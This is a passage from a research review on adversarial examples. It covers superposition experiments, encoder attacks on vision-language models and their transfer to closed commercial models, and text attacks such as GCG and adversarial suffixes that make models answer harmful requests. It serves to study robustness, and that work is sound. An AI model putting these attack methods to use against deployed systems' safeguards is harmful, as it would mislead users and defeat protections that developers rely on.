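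But robust accuracy is almost the same at every width. Because accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy and robust accuracy doesn't, Stevinson and colleagues conclude that low capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. Their own account doesn't fit these results well either. At a width of ten, every class can have its own direction and the match is close to zero, yet the attack succeeds on most images. Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy is 20% at a width of two and about 15% at ten, the reverse of the 2025 trend. Overlap between classes in the last layer seems to shape the attacks but not to be necessary for them. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, but this experiment doesn't control them.

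The 2025 version also gives a case of vulnerability without superposition. A network learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. It turned each number into sine and cosine values at a few frequencies and stored these values in directions at right angles to each other. An attacker could still fool it by adding small waves at the same frequencies to the input. None of these attacks worked on networks that had learned other frequencies. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, at least in their artificial task, but not necessary.

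### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct all 100. A learned feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared lengths approximates the number of features the network stores. Dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

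One experiment tested how superposition affects robustness by training 30 networks on data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Networks trained on sparser data represented more features per dimension, and small perturbations caused larger errors in their reconstructed features. The exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

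In the other experiment, they changed robustness and measured superposition. They trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with the same range of sparsity. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair that the paper compares in detail, the network trained this way had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Many were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

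The evidence is good for these small networks. But the first experiment changes superposition by changing sparsity, which also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make a network look more robust. Storing more features also gives an attacker more of them to alter, which could make a network more vulnerable even without extra overlap. The measured outcome is also an error in reconstructing the input rather than a wrong label.

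### Looking for overlap with sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained on the activations x of one layer. It turns them into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations by adding up learned directions dᵢ:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Σ zᵢ · dᵢ

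ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards using few directions. Another version sets all but the k largest values of z to zero. If the method works, each direction corresponds to one feature, even when the layer stores more features than it has neurons.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against L2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the network was more robust. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to describe, and say they can't think of another change that would produce the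 result.

The feature account suggests another reason an autoencoder might reconstruct a network's activations better after adversarial training. If the training makes the network discard fragile features, its activations will contain less for the autoencoder to describe, whether or not the discarded features overlapped with others. This loss of features may also be linked to reduced superposition, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that networks discard fragile features partly because they interfere with other features. Better reconstruction alone can't distinguish between the two causes. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in the ResNet18s to see whether robustness followed, as they had in the small networks.

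In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 directions on average and images altered by PGD activated 351, which is consistent with an attack that alters many features at once. But images altered by the one-step gradient method activated only 128. The higher count for PGD may also have nothing to do with overlap, because a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more directions to describe any unusual activation.

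A test by Stevinson and colleagues on a CLIP vision encoder partly addresses this concern. They took images that the encoder had classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly afterwards, and replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to only 1% or 2% in three of the layers tested, and to 11% in the last. The attack still works, then, when the activations consist only of directions learned from ordinary images. This suggests that attacks work largely through features the encoder normally uses, but it doesn't show that those features interfere with each other.

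### Measuring superposition by entropy

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a new measure. They train a sparse autoencoder, add up how strongly each direction i is active over many inputs, and divide by the total for all directions to get a share pᵢ. The effective number of features F and the amount of superposition ψ (psi) are then

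F = exp( −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ )

ψ = F / N

where N is the number of neurons. The sum in the first formula, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. A value of ψ above 1 means that the layer stores more effective features than it has neurons. In small networks where the researchers could measure superposition directly, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

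They applied the measure to networks trained against attacks of increasing strength on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Adversarial training could as much as double the number of features when there were two classes, but it reduced the number by up to 60% when there were ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the later ones ended up with up to four times as many as they started with.

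Bereska and colleagues explain this by how hard the task is relative to the network's size. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to give some features up. This explanation, which no one has tested directly, could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18s had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and so had less spare capacity.

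The results refute the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that interference helps attackers. The measure depends on how evenly activity is spread across features, not on the angles between them. A network could store more features and still be safer if it arranged them to interfere less, or if the new features were harder to alter. In a layer with ψ below 1, the number of features can also grow without forcing any overlap. Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons, because the counts change with the autoencoder's settings. The attack strengths, which run from 0.1 to 0.3, are another reason for caution, because if these are L∞ budgets, even the lowest is about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

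The study also measured a small language model, Pythia-70M. One early layer has far more effective features than neurons, although the paper gives the number of features as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. Features in language models therefore probably share space, but the study didn't test adversarial attacks on the model.

### Two explanations of transfer

The toy experiments provide another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, a finding that seemed to favour the feature account. The data can lead two networks to arrange their features in the same way, and the same interference then causes errors in both.

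In the experiment with independent classes, every number in the inputs is real evidence for its class, and the networks all used that evidence well enough to exceed 95% clean accuracy. Yet only 5% to 18% of attacks transferred between them. Networks can learn the same predictive features and still have different weaknesses, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a perturbation exploits a fault unrelated to the data. Successful transfer doesn't prove that the perturbation contains the target class's features either. In the seven-class example, an attack towards class 2 consists mostly of evidence for classes 3 and 4 and against classes 6 and 7.

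Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains why networks can learn from relabelled images. Their reasoning works in the seven-class example if the targets are random and a new learner assigns each input to the class whose average perturbation is closest to it. The average perturbation towards class 2 follows the overlaps, so it is largest for class 2, 0.62 times as large for the neighbours, and negative for the others. An ordinary input from class 2 is closest to this average, and the same holds for the other classes, so the learner gets all seven right.

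The same calculation gives a different result with fixed targets. If each class's target is its neighbour on the circle, the learner gets every class wrong. It succeeds only if the target is almost opposite the class. The 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues found with fixed targets is therefore harder to explain by interference alone. However, the calculation leaves out the unaltered part of the input, and a network with thousands of features may behave differently from one with seven.

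The two explanations may also overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that store which words occur together in internet text. They found that interference can be helpful when features are correlated, because the network arranges features that often occur together so that they raise each other's readings. If whiskers and fur usually appear in the same photographs, a network that detects fur can reasonably raise its reading for whiskers. An attacker who adds a faint fur texture then exploits both interference and a useful but fragile pattern.

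Researchers could test whether perturbations transfer between networks because they contain real patterns of the target class or because of interference. They could train networks on the same photographs, to the same accuracy, but fix the class directions in the last layer in a different order for each network. Transfer should persist if the perturbations contain real patterns, but fall as the arrangements become less alike if it depends on interference. Pairs of networks with the same fixed arrangement would show how much fixing the directions itself affects transfer. The toy experiments can't replace this test because they changed the correlations in the data and the arrangement together. Even with this design, the earlier layers could converge, so a high transfer rate would be ambiguous unless the researchers controlled those layers too.

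Extensively pretrained networks may provide a partial test. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images, then added the narrow layer. The classes spread out almost evenly, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Attacks that depend on this arrangement should transfer poorly between runs. But all the runs start from the same trained layers, so attacks could still transfer by exploiting those layers.

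Evidence on network shape is harder to fit with superposition. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the superposition account reply that a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so its narrow layers need not be more crowded. Critics answer that each layer must still pass on the information that later layers use, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to do it with. Depth may also improve robustness for unrelated reasons. Measuring feature overlap in both kinds of network would help settle the question.

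## Measured attacks on images given to multimodal models

Most of the experiments on features and superposition used small classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. A multimodal model answers in words, and several parts of the model between the pixels and the words could weaken or strengthen a perturbation. Researchers usually measure the effect through captioning or visual question answering. For captioning, they compare the model's descriptions of a picture before and after the attack. For visual question answering, they ask something with a known answer, such as how many animals the picture shows.

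### From pixels to answer

With x for the image and q for the question, the common design computes

h = V(x)

z = P(h)

answer = LM(z, q)

V is the vision encoder, LM is the language model, and P is the projection, a small network that connects them. The attacker changes only x, so the perturbation can affect the answer only through h.

An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the language model. Suppose someone altered a photograph of a tank until the encoder returned exactly the vectors it returns for a photograph of an ambulance. The projection and the language model would receive the same numbers as for the ambulance, so the model would answer every question as if the picture showed the ambulance. The limit on how much the attacker may change the image normally rules out an exact match, but an approximate one may be enough.

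Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this on four small open models. Their targeted attack picks a second image x′ at random and minimises

‖V(x + δ) − V(x′)‖²

Their untargeted attack instead maximises the distance between V(x + δ) and V(x). That distance has no gradient when δ is zero, so the search starts from a small amount of random noise. Each attack ran for 50 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The models then described each picture in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

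| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success, 13/255 | Targeted success, 13/255 | Targeted success, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

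The untargeted figures are probably somewhat too high. Zini and colleagues don't report how often harmless noise of the same size would lead the judging model to call two descriptions different, and their smallest budget is above the usual 8/255. The targeted figures may be too low. Any change allowed at 13/255 is also allowed at 51/255, so a success rate that hardly rises suggests that the search failed to use the larger budget. Phi's 2% might even be the rate at which the judge mistakes unrelated descriptions for similar ones, so it is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

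An attack's effect also depends on which encoder output it targets. *VEAttack* (2025), which describes an earlier attack on the encoder alone, notes that CLIP's encoder returns one vector summarising the image and one for each patch, and that only the patch vectors go to the language model. An attack on the summary vector therefore affects the answer only if it also disturbs the patch vectors.

### Whether the disturbance grows or shrinks

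*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) measured how much attacks disturbed a model's internal vectors, using 500 image pairs in which the attack had flipped the answer. The length of the change divided by the length of the original vector averaged 0.057 for the image vectors after projection and 0.026 for the text positions deep in the language model. The disturbance seems to shrink by more than half, but a change of under 3% was still enough to flip the answer.

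But these two numbers don't measure the same signal at two stages. The second is measured at the positions of the question's words, which also carry the unaltered question, so the same amount of wrong visual information would produce a smaller relative change there. The comparison also includes only successful attacks, 500 in total.

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) compares images on which attacks succeed with images on which they fail. It uses the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which words they favour. It reports that the language model amplifies the corrupted signal for susceptible images and suppresses it for resistant ones, and concludes that resistance arises in the language model, not the encoder. This is compatible with attacks on the encoder alone, because the disturbance enters through the encoder but the language model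 may still determine whether it changes the answer.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a picture's content during an attack. The attack it uses only pushes a model's internal vectors away from their usual values. Each linear map inside the model scales vectors by different factors, called singular values, along a set of perpendicular directions. A vector along a direction with a singular value of 2 doubles in length, while one along a direction with a singular value of 0.001 nearly vanishes. In some layers, the vectors drifted towards directions that the next map nearly erases, although the attack did not target those directions. The drift didn't appear in the attention layers.

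They then designed an attack that seeks those directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, seeking them was enough by itself to beat six other attacks, while seeking the most amplified directions did little damage. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because they changed the direction and observed the effect. The budgets were tiny, from about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255, and at 0.8/255 a LLaVA model described a photograph of an ambulance as an unrelated car crash. So an attack can work by making later layers lose information about what the picture shows, even if the disturbance doesn't grow.

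The study is less convincing about why some models are more vulnerable. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-VL suffered most because it has the most directions of this kind. But they found a singular value below 0.001 in a larger share of LLaVA's maps (27.7%) than of Qwen2.5-VL's (24.9%) or Gemma 3's (12.2%). These percentages also measure how many maps have at least one such direction, not how many directions each model has.

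### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA uses a simple projection to pass CLIP's vectors to the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision adds cross-attention layers, which let the language model use the image repeatedly. The researchers used untargeted PGD to attack the images for 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs.

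| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA, share of accuracy lost | Llama, share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 8% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 10% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 12% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 23% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 41% | 25% |

(Llama's clean accuracy in the last run was 41.6%.)

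Llama never lost more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA lost up to 36, and Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in this setup. They tentatively credit its cross-attention layers, its larger encoder and its training on about 6 billion image-text pairs, compared with fewer than a million for LLaVA. Because the models differ in all three ways, the experiment can't show which difference matters.

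The conclusion is doubtful. Llama lost a larger share of its original accuracy than LLaVA at every budget up to 16/255, the range in which a person might miss the change. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to details of their implementation, such as the prompt format. With accuracy that low, Llama may have guessed many of its right answers from the question alone. An attack on the image can't change those answers, which could explain why Llama's losses levelled off at about ten points.

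The attack also seems weak. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the photograph with any image, including one that shows the opposite of the right answer, yet LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose between 8/255 and 128/255, which would not happen with a thorough search. PGD ran for only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest, compared with 1,000 in the study by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues. The formula that Fox and colleagues give for each step also leaves out the correct answer, so it is unclear how directly the attack worked against that answer. The scoring was generous too, since any answer that contained a right one counted as correct. LLaVA's 79.0% at 8/255 therefore doesn't show how accurate it would be under a strong attack. Fox and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions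 of another open model, OpenFlamingo.

### Image resolution and the size of the language model

Fox and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran PGD attacks on several open models. They reported that neither a higher input resolution nor a larger language model improved robustness, but some prompt changes helped slightly.

The claim about resolution agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. But none of the newer studies described here varied resolution while keeping everything else the same.

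The 2026 results mostly support the claim about the language model. FastVLM has the largest language model of the four that Zini and colleagues tested, and the untargeted attack succeeded on it almost every time. They note that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same vision encoder as the 3-billion-parameter one. If the encoder weights are also the same, a perturbation that moves the encoder's output for one model moves it equally for the other. The larger language model might still be unaffected by the disturbance, and *Corrupted but Correct* gives some reason to think that language models differ in how much such disturbances affect them. A good test would attach language models of several sizes to one frozen encoder and attack each complete model with the same strong method. Comparing LLaVA with Llama can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in encoder,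 adapter and training set.

### Wrinkles instead of noise

Pixel noise changes many colour values slightly and leaves every object in place. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, tried the kind of distortion that creased paper or cloth produces. Their method works in four steps:

1. Generate an artificial surface by adding up ripples at large, medium and small scales around random centres.
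2. Shift each point of the picture by an amount proportional to the slope of the surface there.
3. Adjust the brightness to follow the surface.
4. Use a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best settings, to find wrinkles that make a CLIP model misclassify the picture while it still looks fairly natural. The search uses the model's scores but no gradients, with at most 350 trials per image.

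They then gave the distorted pictures to models that use the same CLIP encoder. GPT-4 scored the captions and answers.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, random wrinkles | Captions, best wrinkles | Answers, clean | Answers, best wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 68 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 64 | 40 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 45 | 14 |
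| BLIP-2 | 75.1 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 63 | 32 |

The "random" version, which appears to use wrinkles with unoptimised settings, lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score by 22 points, and using a search to optimise the settings lowered it by only two more. Much of the effect therefore resembles ordinary distribution shift, such as natural variation in how people photograph things, more than an attack on a model's particular weaknesses.

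The changes are also visible. GPT-4o's rating of how natural the pictures looked fell from 3.65 to between 2.29 and 2.72 for the best wrinkles. The permitted settings can darken some areas to 40% of their original brightness, and the study doesn't separate the effect of darkening from that of warping. Hu and colleagues also didn't ask people to describe the distorted pictures, so some of the models' errors may occur on images that are hard for anyone to read.

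The study compares wrinkles with changes in light and shadow, not with pixel noise. An earlier lighting attack had lowered LLaVA-1.5's answer score to 48, and wrinkles lowered it by three points more. A fair comparison with pixel noise would be difficult because the usual limit on how much each pixel can change makes little sense for a deformation. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel can change a colour value by the full 255. One could instead match the two attacks by how often people still describe the picture correctly. The evidence so far suggests that pixel noise does far more damage for a given visible change when the attacker has the model's weights, while wrinkles can do harm without being optimised.

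### Why the 2024 attacks did not transfer

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) divides the transfer of an encoder attack into two steps, either of which can fail. The perturbation must first shift the victim encoder's output vectors as it shifted those of the attacker's own encoder. The shifted vectors must then change the output of the victim's language model.

Altered images can weaken a multimodal model's refusals, but Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Rando and colleagues (2024) separately reported that images made for this purpose did not transfer from one model to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the difference between changing a network's input and changing its internal vectors.

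They consider a network that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector and w reads the answer from it. A second network has the same internal vectors rotated by a matrix Q, and reads them with a correspondingly rotated w. The two networks give identical answers to every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if someone adds a vector δ directly to the internal vectors, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second effect is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, and for the best attack on the first network its average size relative to the first effect is about

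√( 2 / (πH) )

With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, so the attack hardly transfers at all.

The mathematics is sound, but applying it to images requires another step. Gupta and colleagues argue that a multimodal model's real input is text, and that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal vectors. They found that image attacks could transfer between two models whose vectors were similar enough after the projection. But pixels are also an input that models share. If a perturbation makes two encoders respond as they would to a picture of a dog, each model's projection and language model will turn the resulting vectors into the word "dog", even if the two models' vectors differ. Transfer should fail mainly when an attack depends on vectors that no ordinary picture produces, because models have no common way of interpreting them.

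### Transfer to closed models

The 2026 results fit this account, since attacks that change what a picture seems to show do transfer to other models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD to bring an image's vector close to a target's in several public CLIP models at once. In one experiment they perturbed photographs of ten celebrities, each towards the other nine, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and asked closed and open models who was in the picture.

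| Model | Named the intended person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

(GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people. The last column would include any photograph that a model couldn't name before the attack.)

As in the tests by Zini and colleagues, it was much easier to keep the models from recognizing what a picture showed than to make them see something the attacker had chosen. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, presumably because the models read the words, and Zhang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 32/255 for some of these pictures.

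More elaborate attack methods succeed more often. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on 1,000 image pairs for each of five closed models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). Its method succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, against 45.2% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the new method succeeded in 55.7% of cases and the better of two earlier methods in 25.0%, so testing only the earlier methods would have made this model seem about twice as resistant as it was.

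Newer model versions don't seem to be reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Attacks can also work through the websites ordinary users see. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

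### Shared features, shared encoders or faults of one model

Many tests on open models don't show whether an attack transfers because the models have learned similar features or because they share an encoder. Hu and colleagues optimised wrinkles on OpenAI's CLIP, and these affected LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2, but the versions in the table all contain that same encoder. The wrinkles therefore only had to pass the second step of transfer, from the encoder to the answer.

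The closed models provide better evidence for shared features, though their developers don't disclose the encoders. Several of these products could use the same public encoder, but it is unlikely that all of them do, since the attacks transferred to models from at least six developers. The attack method also favours shared patterns. Nakkiran's attack looked for perturbations that fooled one network while its siblings kept the right answer. Zhang and colleagues did nearly the reverse, searching for perturbations that worked on several encoders together and randomly altering the image during the search. Such a search would rarely find a perturbation that depends on one encoder's exact weights or on a precise arrangement of pixels.

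It is less clear what the encoders share. Li and colleagues found that networks trained in different ways rely on different fragile patterns, so transfer from CLIP may mean that the closed models' encoders also learned from captioned images. Similar training data could also have led the encoders to arrange their features alike, so the same interference would fool them all. In the celebrity experiment, success rates varied with whether the two people shared attributes such as gender. Both explanations predict this, because similar faces probably have similar features and overlapping directions.

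Some attacks exploit faults specific to one model. *Hidden Tail* (2025) made images that cause Qwen2.5-VL to generate text without stopping, by acting on the special tokens that the model uses to control its output. These images did not work on models from other developers, or even on the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The study attributes this to differences in how models handle their special tokens. A model does not learn from photographs when to stop writing, so this kind of attack cannot rely on the patterns that many encoders learn from them, as an attack on recognition can.

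### Full access and deployed systems

Tests that use a model's weights apply directly to open models, because anyone can download the weights and run the same attack. They also apply to products built on a public encoder, even if the rest of the product is secret. The encoder is therefore an obvious place for a defence, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several adversarially trained encoders.

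A model's failure under a full-access attack is stronger evidence than its success, because a high score may only mean that the attack was weak, as was probably the case for LLaVA at 255/255.

Attack success rates measured with full access to an open model can't be assumed to hold for a closed one. A deployed system may resize, compress or randomly transform an image before its encoder receives it, read any text in the image, or decline to answer. Only tests on the system itself can measure the combined effect. Such tests understate what a determined attacker could do, because someone who can query the system privately can try many perturbed images and publish only one that works. At a targeted success rate of 22% per image, the attacker would need about five attempts on average if the attempts were independent. The same rate is much less informative about the risk from a single image that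 the attacker can't test first. Developers can also change a closed model at any time, so each figure applies only to the version tested.

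## Measured attacks on text given to language models

Text reaches a language model without passing through a vision encoder, and anyone who uses the model can send it text. But an attacker can't change a word by 8/255. Researchers therefore use other limits, depending on the kind of change:

| Change | Usual limit | Would a reader notice it? | Could a user enter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Number of characters | Usually, as typing errors | Yes |
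| Synonym swaps | Number of words, and closeness in meaning | Often not | Yes |
| An added string that looks meaningless | Length and position | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to token vectors | Length of the vectors | There is nothing to read | No |

### What counts as a small change

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) measures the effect of random typing errors, which are not chosen to do the most damage. At the highest error rate tested, OLMo models lost less than ten points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Reasoning suffered more, with Qwen's accuracy on maths problems falling from about 40% to 27% at an error rate of 70%. An attacker who chooses which characters to change should need fewer edits to do the same damage.

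Synonym attacks usually target classifiers. According to *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), TextFooler ranks words by importance and replaces them with synonyms, while BERTAttack uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the context. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes another method that limits how many words are replaced and how far each substitute can differ in meaning from the original.

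These limits don't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers found synonym swaps in scientific papers hard to locate even when told that the text had been attacked. But a swap that reads naturally can still change a fact. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human raters judged only 7% of one team's altered texts to have kept their meaning. They judged that 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The team's automatic scores were much better. One likely reason for the changed meanings is that a language model may suggest an antonym, which fits the grammar as well as a synonym does. A fact-checking model may be right to change its verdict if "rose" becomes "fell" in a claim.

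An added string avoids this problem when the task makes clear that the string is irrelevant. For example, a model may have to say which of two words is longer and ignore everything after the second word. A reader would notice the string immediately, so the attack is useful mainly where nobody reads the input.

Attacks that change token vectors directly, often called soft-token attacks, are the closest counterpart to pixel noise. The attacker replaces a token's vector with any list of numbers and improves it by gradient descent. An ordinary user can't do this, because a product accepts text and looks up the vectors itself. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length during the search, and that a few unrestricted ones soon made an attack succeed nearly every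 time. Such attacks can suggest an upper limit on what text could do, and some defenders use them in training, but their success rates don't apply to people typing into a chat window.

### Searching for tokens with a gradient

For real text, the attacker has to choose among whole tokens. Let e be the vector of the current token at some position, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, where a low loss means that the model gives the attacker's answer. Replacing the token with one whose vector is e′ changes the loss by roughly

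(e′ − e) · g

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, testing each replacement directly would take 50,000 runs of the model for a single position. But the estimate is reliable only close to e, and other tokens are rarely close, so the attack uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on the shortlisted replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the main attack used in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), follows this general approach. The paper also tested BEAST, which builds a string token by token without gradients and keeps the most successful partial strings.

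This loss doesn't reward readable text, so the result usually looks like gibberish. An attacker who wants one string to work on many inputs can average the loss over a set of such inputs.

### Do the strings carry features?

In *Unleashing the Unseen* (earlier titled "Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too"), Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations exploit features also holds for text. They took 1,000 harmless requests and had a model write the answers either as poems or as structured points. For each format, they searched for one string that made a model produce those answers when the string was added after the requests. They then added each string to 500 other harmless requests and to 520 harmful ones that a model should refuse.

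| Format and model | Harmless requests answered in the format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Poem, Llama 2 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Points, Llama 2 | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Poem, Mistral | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Points, Mistral | 88.6% | 88.3% |

(The middle column gives the judgement of human readers. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them, but it found the format in only 38.4% of Mistral's answers in points.)

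A string that looks meaningless can therefore steer unrelated requests consistently. This consistency is partly by design, because the search favored strings that worked across many requests. The result shows that such strings exist, but not that attackers' strings usually work this way.

Zhao and colleagues' second experiment is closer to that question. They searched for strings that made models answer harmful requests, then added these strings to harmless requests. Some of the strings gave the answers a recognisable style, such as constant repetition or a slant towards basic programming. But they picked these cases by inspection and acknowledge that other strings had no such visible effect. They add that those strings might carry a feature that people fail to recognise, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

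*FlipJev* (2026) tested whether the feature explanation holds for a classifier called Jev. Its strings changed Jev's answer on 122 of 264 documents that weren't used to find them. One explanation is that Jev followed the string as a command. The other is that particular words shift the answer towards one label, regardless of any instruction they express. Adding an instruction about the document's boundary should weaken a command, but the strings then changed 155 answers. Strings aimed at one type of answer changed that type 37% of the time, but changed another type in the same request only 3% of the time. Both results favour the second explanation, but they don't show whether the same words predict that label in ordinary documents, as a non-robust feature must.

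### Transfer between models

Strings optimized for useful tasks transfer fairly well between models. *RLPrompt* (2022) used trial and error to find prompts that improved a model's performance on tasks such as classification. The best prompts were often gibberish, yet they kept much of their effect on other models. Prompts found on small models worked as well or better on larger ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) searched for unreadable prompts that make a model as likely as possible to give the answers it gives to a readable prompt. These also transferred between models.

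Strings that defeat refusals transfer much less reliably. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined a claim that such strings work universally and found that strings optimised on several models together transferred inconsistently. They transferred especially poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had trained them on judgements of which answers are better. Strings optimised on those models didn't transfer reliably either. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than strings from Qwen did on Llama 3.2, and that success also depended on the request.

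The two kinds of string may differ because of how the models are trained. Most language models learn from similar text, so they probably connect similar words with similar tasks. But each developer trains its model to refuse in its own way, so there is no reason to expect a string that exploits one model's refusal training to work on another. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies also used different models and search methods.

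Nakkiran's method, which fools one network but not others with the same design and different random starting weights, would separate the two causes better. The PolyPythia series already includes small language models that differ in this way, so a version for text shouldn't take much compute.

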